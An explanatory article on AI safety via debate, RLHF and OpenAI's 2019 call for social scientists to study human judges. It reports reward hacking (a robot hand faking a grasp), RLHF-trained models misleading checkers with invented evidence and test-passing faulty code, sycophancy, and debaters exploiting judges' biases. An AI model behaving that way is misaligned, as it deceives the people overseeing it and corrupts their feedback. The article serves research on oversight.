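# AI safety debate, its human judges and the social scientists recruited to study them

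## What debate is and what it is meant to solve

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, in the original plan a person, decides which of them won. The winner is rewarded and the loser penalized, so over many rounds both learn to argue in whatever way wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that true answers would be the easiest to defend. Whether they are depends heavily on the judge, which is why *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) called for experiments on people as well as on machines.

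### Training on human judgements

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, which makes it fluent without making it helpful or honest. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for addressing this. People compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second predicts people will like. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of the company's crowd workers.

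Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the approach could teach complex behaviour to simulated robots and players of Atari video games. A person watched two clips of a second or two each and picked the better one. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a neural network that gives each clip a score r, so that the scores reproduced the person's choices:

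P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The person only had to recognise a backflip, so nobody had to define one in code. Each clip had a predicted score. Two clips with equal scores each had a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raised the higher-scoring clip's chance to about 73%. A learning algorithm adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise its predicted score, the person compared new clips, and the cycle repeated.

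People can fail to recognize whether a system has done its task, as OpenAI found in 2017. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers could see what had gone wrong, they could easily fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

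The robot hand is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that flawed ratings tend to reward. They see the same danger in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI model gives the ratings, and expect it to be worst when the rater is weaker than the model being trained.

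In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far human approval and correctness can diverge on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. They hired people to check a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the stories, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that checkers accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it. The trained model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the story or invent it, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

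The models in that study were small and the time limits tight, so the percentages do not apply to current systems with patient reviewers. For programming, the researchers also used two simple automatic tests per program as a stand-in for human approval during training. The results still matter because a hurried checker is a fair model of any checker whose task exceeds what they can verify, and because nobody had set out to train a deceptive model.

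*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how one such fault grows. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, the reward model learns that preference. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Agreement becomes more common whenever the average of exp(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. When β is small, a slightly higher average score is enough. Experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) point to a similar effect. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to above 80%, and on the Marketplace benchmark it also produced more weasel words, unverified claims and other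 misleading language.

More time and better raters would fix some of this, but not the cases where human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding whether a large body of safety research shows a new model to be safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training on approval in such cases concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

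Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor could not check unaided. Most of these methods use the AI's own abilities to help the supervisor. Iterated amplification, for example, builds the answer to a hard question out of answers to easier ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches.

### The debate game

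Irving and colleagues begin by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks for a machine to copy. Other tasks, such as a backflip, a person can't demonstrate but can recognise when done well. On harder tasks still, a person may study an answer and miss its flaw. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and someone would then have to point that out. Debate continues this exchange until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to settle.

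The basic game has five parts:

1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. A possible instruction is that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

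The system trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to reach superhuman strength at Go and chess. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the game stays hard. Training requires more debates than people could judge, so a reward model would learn to predict human verdicts and would decide most of the debates. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned to open with answers that survive attack.

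Go also shows why a weak judge might be enough. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But if another copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* states the central hypothesis that optimal play in this game results in true, useful answers. The hypothesis rests on the premise, from Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with a game in which two debaters can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and points to a small rectangle with the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob claims that it shows a dog, so he has to explain the green and calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now has to invent another explanation that fits everything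 he has said so far, while Alice can refute him by finding a single flaw in his story.

If the premise holds, the game should have honest Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues also hoped that training would find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. If they were less capable, developers would have a reason to prefer the unsafe systems. Irving and colleagues presented all of this as something to test by experiment.

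The rules of debate reward the debaters for convincing the judge and don't refer to truth. They favour true answers only if the judge can recognise a sound refutation. If the judge prefers a comfortable falsehood, a debater's best strategy may be to argue for it.

### Why one line of argument can stand for many

The standard illustration of debate is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. This answer is hard to assess on its own, because a better destination may exist. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had forgotten about the passport and now leans towards Alice. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, so she resigns, and Bali wins.

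The judge would have decided wrongly by stopping at Alice's objection, so the debate ends when a debater gives up, not when the judge feels sure.

The debate could have gone many other ways. In one example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Alice's side says that Bali is too hot, Bob's side replies that the judge prefers heat to cold, Alice's side says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob's side points out that it is January. Other debates could bring up cost or jet lag. The complete case for Bali is the whole tree of these arguments and replies, which grows very fast. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million different debates, and the judge reads only one of them.

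A single line of argument can be enough for the judge because each debater has a reason to choose the strongest one. Alice wants to win and, if she is good at the game, can foresee how each line would end. If jet lag had been a fatal objection to Bali, she would have raised it instead of the passport. When the passport objection fails, the judge can take this as evidence that her other objections would have failed too, without hearing them. Debaters also have a reason to choose their opening answers well, since naming a mediocre destination gives the opponent a chance to name a better one. Irving and colleagues drew an analogy with complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are, which gave them some reason to think that a limited judge could in principle settle very hard questions this way.

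The inference needs rules that would seem odd in a debate between people. If Alice responds to the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she loses, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her original answer, Alaska, which she has now abandoned. A debater also needs to refute only one of an opponent's claims, even if the opponent made several. Without that rule, the debaters would have to cover every branch of the argument, and the debate would no longer be short.

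Debate also needs strong debaters. If Alice overlooks the fatal objection, her defeat reveals little about Bali. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* acknowledges that answers would get worse in that case, but expresses hope that misleading arguments would still lose if the two sides were well matched. Conclusions that rest on many weak clues are harder to debate, because an opponent can discredit one clue even when the combined case is still good. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can successfully attack only clues whose strength was overstated, but they add that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

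### The 2018 image experiment

In 2018 language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network they had already trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

Two debaters then saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each named its digit at the start. They took turns revealing pixels to the classifier that served as judge, and the debater whose digit it then scored higher won. A debater could not misreport a pixel, but it could choose misleading ones. In one game the liar revealed the lower curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest debater replied with pixels from the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

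| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar not held to one digit | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| Four | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column shows the main result. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted a win for the honest side only if it won all nine, so a poor choice of digit could not hurt the liar. Even so, much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit. When any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar, debate still beat random pixels, but by much less.

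The debaters were a search program, not trained models. For every move, the program tested thousands of continuations on the judge itself, which gave the liar an excellent opportunity to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. The honest debater usually won anyway, which is a fairly strong result within the experiment's own terms. But no person judged these games, so the premise about human judges remained untested. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for general readers, states that the judge stands in for a human only metaphorically. The debaters could show the judge only true pixels, whereas a debate in sentences can include false ones, and a digit classifier has no opinions that a debater could flatter.

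The researchers tried the photograph game among themselves, using pictures of cats and dogs. The honest player tended to win, but the researchers published no counts. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie quickly, a difficulty an AI debater might not have.

### Terms used in later experiments

Many later studies copied the digit game's information asymmetry, in which the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters who could think better than the judge, but the AI systems of the time were mostly weaker than people, so they settled for debaters who knew more. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created the asymmetry with science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments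 and the short quotations they chose to reveal, which the software certified as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help to the judge.

This makes experiments possible, but it tests only part of the original idea. A single quotation can often correct a judge who lacks a document, but a judge who cannot follow a proof may still not understand it after reading every line. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks in mathematics, logic and other fields where the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability.

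The usual measure of success is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer known to be correct. Guessing between two answers yields 50%. Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, but debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. If the debaters have not been trained to debate, high accuracy shows that the judge can handle those debaters, but not that the judge could handle debaters trained at length against that same judge.

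An accuracy figure for debate also needs a baseline. The simplest is the judge answering alone. The most common is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may question the adviser. Michael and colleagues assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time and allowed it twice the words of one debater, so that the judge received as much argument per round as in a debate. They designed this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert they cannot trust and nobody contradicts that expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position.

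Ordinary consultancy assigns the adviser the wrong answer on half of all questions. Real chatbots are not designed to argue this way, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Their study also included open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats open consultancy as the cleaner comparison because it removes the critic without forcing the adviser to argue for something false. Beating ordinary consultancy is therefore weaker evidence for debate than beating open consultancy, or a judge working alone, by the same margin.

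## The 2019 argument that AI safety needs social scientists

In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate proposal, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who also worked at OpenAI, addressed the problem of the judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that developers hoped to teach AI systems what people want by asking people questions, but that some of the answers would be wrong, partly because of how the researchers asked. Debate could correct those errors or make them worse, depending on how good the judge was. Nobody knew whether people were good enough judges. Experiments could test this, but the researchers building the systems had no training in experiments on people.

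### Debate as an amplifier of the judge

People may answer a question wrongly because they are biased, lack specialist knowledge, or cannot do the reasoning in the time they have. The right answer may also depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to return. In one community, the right answer may be at least half. Researchers could learn this by asking earlier players how much the second player should return, but not by asking how much most players do return. As another example of the effect of wording, OpenAI's announcement of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* said that including the word "morally" in a question can change how wrong people judge an action to be.

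Irving and Askell suggested defining the right answer as the one a person would give after setting aside their biases, learning everything relevant and thinking for as long as necessary. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can actually do this, and Irving and Askell doubted that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements involve more than reasoning. Debate is meant to approximate it quickly. The debaters look for the considerations the judge would eventually have reached and raise the most important ones.

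Debate can help a judge because following an argument is easier than inventing it. Some judges will drop a bias when a debater points it out. Others can check facts but don't know which facts to check. An honest debater can help both. But a judge with strong confirmation bias may accept poor evidence for what they already believe and refuse to hear why it is poor. The best debater for that judge could be, in Irving and Askell's words, "quite malicious".

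"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" concluded that debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. If so, it should work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. Askell had described this "positive amplification threshold" in a talk at the 2018 EA Global conference in London and called it speculative. In her account, the effect builds on itself. A fairly reasonable judge who learns of a bias corrects it, and the debaters then train on better verdicts. But if appeals to a judge's worst instincts succeed, the debaters learn to make more of them, and the verdicts get worse.

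The 2018 analogy with complexity theory gives the idea some support. It assumes a judge who never makes a mistake, which implies that some level of judging ability is high enough. Irving and colleagues had already asked in 2018 whether people reach that level. They were particularly worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

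Irving and colleagues also doubted that judges would understand the debates. In one example, the debaters disagree about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is on page 1,729, and Bob says that there is no mistake there. They narrow the dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms the judge has never met. The judge can still settle it if the inference has a simple form: a free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and a thing has only one left adjoint, so there is only one free functor. The judge can see that the conclusion follows without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unconvincing, and they asked whether a debater could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical. They thought this question should be tested by experiment.

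Irving and Askell described the threshold model as "only intuition" and gave two ways it could fail. There might be a very wide middle range of ability in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If, for example, judging a dispute about physics takes different abilities from judging one about ethics, no single study can show that people are good enough judges. Researchers would have to find out which kinds of question people can judge, and an AI system would have to decline the rest.

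### Putting people in the place of the machines

The problems with human judges might appear only in debates held in ordinary conversation about questions that involve values, and the language models of early 2019 could not hold such debates. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said that in OpenAI's language work, a single model still answered a question and a person rated the answer.

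Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters in place of AI systems. Researchers in human-computer interaction use a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person operates what the participant takes to be a machine. In the debate experiments, however, participants would know that the debaters were human. Two people would argue, a third would judge, and AI developers would later apply the lessons to debates between machines. Because these experiments involve no machine learning, they would not have to wait for better models, and people with no background in AI could run them.

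Studying human judges requires a background in experiments on people. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that nobody on the project had ever run an experiment of this kind. Askell, whose training was mainly in formal ethics, told her audience that philosophy was less useful for the purpose than they might think. OpenAI announced that it was hiring, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* invited people from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science, social psychology, neuroscience and law. A computational cognitive scientist later argued, in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, that the need was much narrower than the earlier paper's title suggested, and was for a few researchers with doctorates who could program, analyse data and run large experiments on people.

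Irving and Askell posed the experimental question, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" makes it much harder to answer. If researchers recruit debaters at random and the honest side wins 80% of the time, this may show only that most people are poor liars. With practice, the liars might find a trick that works on nearly every judge, and an AI system trained on a vast number of debates would get far more practice than they would.

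Researchers have to assign one debater to lie, because two people who could choose might both tell the truth out of habit. If the honest side can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an AI system that learned to play optimally would be honest. To approximate this test, researchers have to train debaters, let them practise against each other and keep those who win most often. Changing the task may mean retraining them or finding new ones. Even then, there may be a better lie that nobody has found. One later study, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, recruited half of New York University's debate team.

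### What makes a good test question

Irving and Askell listed nine properties that an experimental task should have. The cat-or-dog photograph game has most of them.

| Property | Reason | The cat-or-dog game |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers know the true answer | They need it to score the judge | Yes |
| The false answer is plausible | An obvious truth wins whatever the judge's ability | Yes, to a judge who sees one or two pixels |
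| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise the judge could answer directly | Yes |
| A full proof would not fit in the debate | Otherwise a debater could win while ignoring the opponent | Yes, a full proof would cover a huge number of pixels |
| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that the judge never sees | Yes, the pixels |
| Liars don't give themselves away | An AI system may not hesitate or change its tone of voice | No |
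| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Comparing many versions of debate takes a lot of data | Yes for questions, since any suitable photograph will do |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | Debate might reduce the bias or amplify it | No |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | AI systems will have to answer questions about science and ethics | No |

Several of these properties conflict. A question needs an answer the researchers can be sure of and a falsehood an intelligent person might believe, so it can't be too hard or too easy. Each further restriction leaves fewer usable questions. Askell added that debaters who know much more than the judge are harder to find in large numbers, and that questions about probabilities are important to test but generally hard for people to judge.

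Debates on realistic questions need expert debaters, who may be bad at lying. Few fields, with the possible exceptions of law, politics and philosophy, train people to construct a coherent false account. If a physicist argues badly for a wrong answer, the honest side may win because of a weakness that an AI system would not share. Irving and Askell suggested paying for better debaters, since machine learning is a well-funded field, or counting knowledge of football or cricket as expertise.

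Tests of bias pose a different problem because people often disagree about the right answer. A study of hiring offers a partial solution. In it, researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, giving some applicants names that sounded white and others names that sounded African American. Otherwise identical CVs got significantly different response rates. Researchers studying debate might not know whether a given applicant deserves an interview, but most would agree that the name shouldn't matter. They could therefore test whether a debater who points out the bias can make judges ignore the name, or whether an opponent can use the name to frighten them. However, judges in such an experiment would know they were being studied, unlike the employers in the hiring study.

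Questions about gambles have definite answers but may be too easy to debate. One of Irving and Askell's examples is a choice between $2 for sure and a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20 on average. If the judge has agreed to go by average winnings, the honest debater can write out this calculation and the dishonest one has no reply, so the task tests arithmetic and reveals little about debate.

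Irving and Askell proposed running many experiments, each with some of the nine properties. This takes longer and can miss problems that appear only when the properties occur together, such as an expert liar exploiting a prejudice in a technical field. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's experiments in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a similar problem. They tried a question about how a slinky, a toy spring, behaves. Videos showed the right answer beyond doubt, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation for it.

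### Seven questions about judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* set out seven questions for social scientists, which later studies have begun to answer.

1. How good are people at judging by default? This question concerns a person chosen at random, with no training. The debaters are not random, because they will have learned either to help that person or to exploit their weaknesses.
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones? They could compare a judge's verdicts with those of experts, of other judges or of people who had more time. Ideally the method would work without known answers, although researchers would need known answers to test it. Selection might also introduce a bias of its own. Irving and colleagues had cited research in 2018 that partly predicted belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
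3. Does judging ability carry over from one subject to another? Expertise often does not, but skill in evaluating arguments might.
4. Can people learn to judge better? Options include practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping, in which people draw the structure of an argument.
5. What kinds of question do people answer well? Some errors about probability may become rarer when a question mentions 10 people in 1,000 instead of 1%. If no wording produces reliable answers, the AI system should express uncertainty.
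6. Can rules make debates easier to judge? Restricting debaters to calm, factual statements seems sensible, but the opposite might be true. The 2018 proposal cited a study in which strong negative emotions reduced belief bias.
7. Do groups judge better than individuals? They could vote, talk the case through or follow a structured procedure such as the Delphi technique, which forecasters use.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding judges to a majority vote makes the result more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem assumes that all judges are equally likely to be right and that their errors are independent. A debater who has learned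 to exploit a bias that most people share will violate the second assumption by causing many judges to make the same error.

Irving and Askell modelled their approach to selecting and training judges on forecasting research. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years. Their success came from particular habits of thought, which improved with practice, and they did better still in teams. A short course in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still visible one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Askell imagined collecting the human feedback for AI training from a vetted pool of such people instead of anonymous crowds.

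The comparison gives some hope that training can improve judges, but judges have a harder job than forecasters. Forecasters can be scored by whether the events they predict happen, but the questions that debate is meant for offer no such check. This makes the third of the seven questions, whether judging ability carries over to new subjects, the most important. If it doesn't, a superjudge's record on physics puzzles is no reason to trust their verdict on a new safety plan. Debaters also train against the judge and may learn to fool them, a problem forecasters don't face when predicting world events.

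### The pilot debates

The OpenAI researchers tried some debates informally before asking for help. For the cat-or-dog game, they built a website where the debaters could write to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge saw on a blank background. Each debater could also reveal one pixel of the photograph. Everything else the debaters told the judge could be false.

In a published example, two debaters argue over whether a photograph of a dog shows a dog or a cat. Red, the honest debater, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks a smaller part of the same ear, where the outline looks pointed, and calls it a cat's ear. Red replies that the cat's head would then have to be in a place where there are only bricks. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red marks a rectangle where the edge of the bricks would then have to cross the ear. The rectangle is all one colour,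 so there is no edge there, and Blue resigns.

One pixel is enough because the threat of revealing it can settle most claims. Irving and colleagues explained that if Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is telling the truth. The debaters can therefore establish many facts without showing any of them.

The honest player usually won, but this result was hard to interpret because a judge could expose a human liar by demanding as many details as possible within 15 seconds. Irving and Askell did not want to run a full version without better experimental design.

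They also tried debates between experts, with a layperson as judge. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly, with a small chance of error, if it can make random choices. The debaters could point to short passages of mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. The researchers prepared a written transcript with very little input from a layperson and then showed it to several other laypeople, so that tone of voice and facial expressions wouldn't reveal who was lying.

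Even the layperson who had been present chose the dishonest debater. Irving, the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had slightly misunderstood his statement of the question, which made his case seem harder to defend than it was. Because the judge said so little, Irving never noticed the misunderstanding and could not correct it.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether any combination of true and false values for a circuit's N inputs makes its output true. Blue, the honest debater, said the time needed probably grows like 2 to the power cN, where c is a constant below one half. Red said it grows only like N². With 100 inputs, Red's formula gives 10,000 steps, while Blue's gives about a million billion if c is close to one half.

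Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the full debate could run to 3,000 words. Red described an invented algorithm and gave it the name of a real one, Shor's algorithm. Red claimed that the computer starts out certain to be in a state that does not solve the problem, and that each step moves some "amplitude" from that state to the solution. Amplitudes are numbers whose squares give the probability of finding the computer in each state. Blue pressed Red to say exactly what one step does, and Red eventually answered that it subtracts an amount from one amplitude and adds the same amount to the other.

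Blue then quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities must always add up to one, and showed that Red's step breaks this rule. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 have squares of 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to one. Moving 0.1 from the first amplitude to the second makes both 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. Red replied that the algorithm corrects the amplitudes after each step by taking a measurement. Blue answered that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate reached its limit. By then the judge needed only some algebra to settle a debate that had started with a question they could not answer. The judge and everyone who later read the transcript correctly picked Blue.

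Irving and Askell wrote that the transcripts were not "real data" and were meant only to show what such a debate might look like. They were right to be cautious, since they had held only a few debates, among people at OpenAI. The satisfiability question has no proven answer, so the "correct" verdict was partly the debaters' own opinion. The judge who took part might have read the liar's face, and the other judges read a transcript that included that judge's questions. The two expert debates were also about different questions, so their results can't show that letting the judge speak made the difference. Askell had said that people in these early trials seemed to change their minds in the right direction, but that there was too little data to be sure.

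The failed debate still influenced Irving's thinking. A judge who speaks helps an honest debater correct misunderstandings, but also shows a dishonest one which prejudices to exploit. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that experiments should give the debaters as much information about the judge as possible, because a method that is safe only while debaters know little about the judge may not withstand very capable debaters. He was firmer in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), saying that "the human needs to talk" and that the original design, in which two machines argued and a person judged at the end, was wrong. He also said that the field had not yet reduced many of its main uncertainties.

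### Whether the experiments could be trusted

Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make an unsafe method look safe. This would happen if the human debaters were worse at lying than future AI systems, or differed from them in any other way that favoured honesty in the experiment. They called it "a hard ask" to expect results from debates between people to hold when much more capable machines do the debating.

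"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" also describes advantages that debate researchers have over most social scientists. Most social scientists study how people behave in ordinary life, so the artificial conditions of a laboratory weaken their results. Debate researchers are designing a procedure and can change the conditions to suit it. They can train judges who need it and exclude those who still judge badly, as long as excluding them doesn't introduce too much bias. This control applies only to the judges, since researchers can't exclude a lie that succeeds in persuading them.

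Developers can also train AI systems to admit ignorance about topics on which people turn out to be unreliable. Irving acknowledged to the Future of Life Institute that this relies on a strong assumption, that it is safe to postpone some decisions. A driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve left or right immediately, but Irving believed that most of the large ethical choices facing humanity can be postponed.

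Irving and Askell thought that comparisons would hold up better than absolute scores. If judges are right 90% of the time under one set of rules, that figure may change with different debaters, but a finding that those rules work better than another set might still hold. Such comparisons are useful for designing debates, but they can't show that debate is safe, because the better of two sets of rules may still leave people below the threshold.

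The case for negative results is stronger. Irving and Askell expected alignment to become harder as AI systems improve, so a method that fails against human liars will probably fail against better ones. An early failure also leaves time to find another method or to slow down dangerous development. OpenAI's experiments soon produced such a failure. Barnes and colleagues found that free-text debates did not work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because skilled liars avoided direct questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The researchers responded by changing the rules. Such a failure can also have a less serious cause, such as honest debaters arguing badly.

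Irving and Askell expected AI methods to change but thought that much of the knowledge about people would remain useful: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That is a fair point about the judges, although the arguments they hear will change as the debaters improve. Irving and Askell also thought that training an advanced AI system might take millions or tens of millions of short human judgements, from thousands or tens of thousands of people. Selecting, training and checking so many judges would require many social scientists, and Irving and Askell wanted the collaboration to begin well before then.

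## Which social-science jobs and grants followed

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* on 19 February 2019, it wrote that it was hiring social scientists to work full time on debate and related experiments. Over the next seven years, the paper's argument visibly influenced some academic studies and one government funding programme, but it led to few identifiable jobs. Advertised posts, filled posts, outside academic work and grants each need separate evidence, because a company can advertise a post and never fill it, and a grant can go to an economist who never runs an experiment.

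### OpenAI's posts and the team that followed

OpenAI asked for people with experience in "human cognition, behavior, and ethics" and in designing rigorous experiments, but did not say how many it wanted. Two weeks later, Irving repeated the invitation on the Future of Life Institute podcast and added that OpenAI was also hiring for machine learning and theory. The openings came from the debate project, whose members knew they had no experience running experiments on people. The paper cannot have caused them, because OpenAI had already decided to hire when it came out.

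OpenAI researchers had also helped organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Its leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who then sat on California's Supreme Court; Margaret Levi, a political scientist; and Federica Carugati, who studies political institutions. The group kept meeting regularly. Its leaders knew more about law and government than about laboratory experiments, so they were better able to advise on whose values an AI system should follow than on how well people judge arguments.

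By the second half of 2019, OpenAI had a team called "Reflection-Humans" running debates between people. Barnes and colleagues list its main researchers as Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Christiano and Irving were two of the three people who proposed debate in 2018. Barnes had been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, according to AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI alignment. Ouyang had a doctorate in cognitive psychology, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for, but the team left no account of how the four came to work there, so it is unclear whether he answered the notice. Askell was not one of the main researchers, though the team thanked her for helpful conversations. The team also paid contractors to take part in the debates.

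The team first planned a fairly conventional study, in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would judge a large number of written debates. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy with and without a debate. But the workers rushed, and the debates failed even with careful judges. The researchers switched to testing new rules mostly among themselves, which was much quicker than collecting enough verdicts for a statistical comparison. The switch probably weakened the case for hiring a specialist in large experiments, whose skills matter most once a method works well enough to measure.

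A later notice, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, shows that the human experiments had become a small part of OpenAI's alignment work. The team grouped them with conceptual research on problems that nobody knew how to oversee, and gave the whole category 20% of its effort. It hoped that successful ideas would move from there to prototypes and eventually to products. Barnes was still at OpenAI and discussing debate in April 2021, and later founded METR, which evaluates AI models. Ouyang led OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. That work also depended on collecting good judgements from people, but did not involve debate.

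### Ought, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Ought, a non-profit research group led by the cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller, had begun its own experiments with people before OpenAI's announcement. Its researchers wanted to know whether people could solve a hard problem by splitting it into small parts if each person saw little beyond their own part, a question that came from iterated amplification. In one series, programmers took short turns at the same problem, each starting from the notes the previous one had left.

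Ought's experiments were therefore a parallel effort, not a result of the 2019 call. Ought was recruiting for similar work at about the same time. The two groups talked to each other, and Barnes and colleagues thanked Stuhlmüller and others at Ought for their help. Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI tool for finding and summarising research papers.

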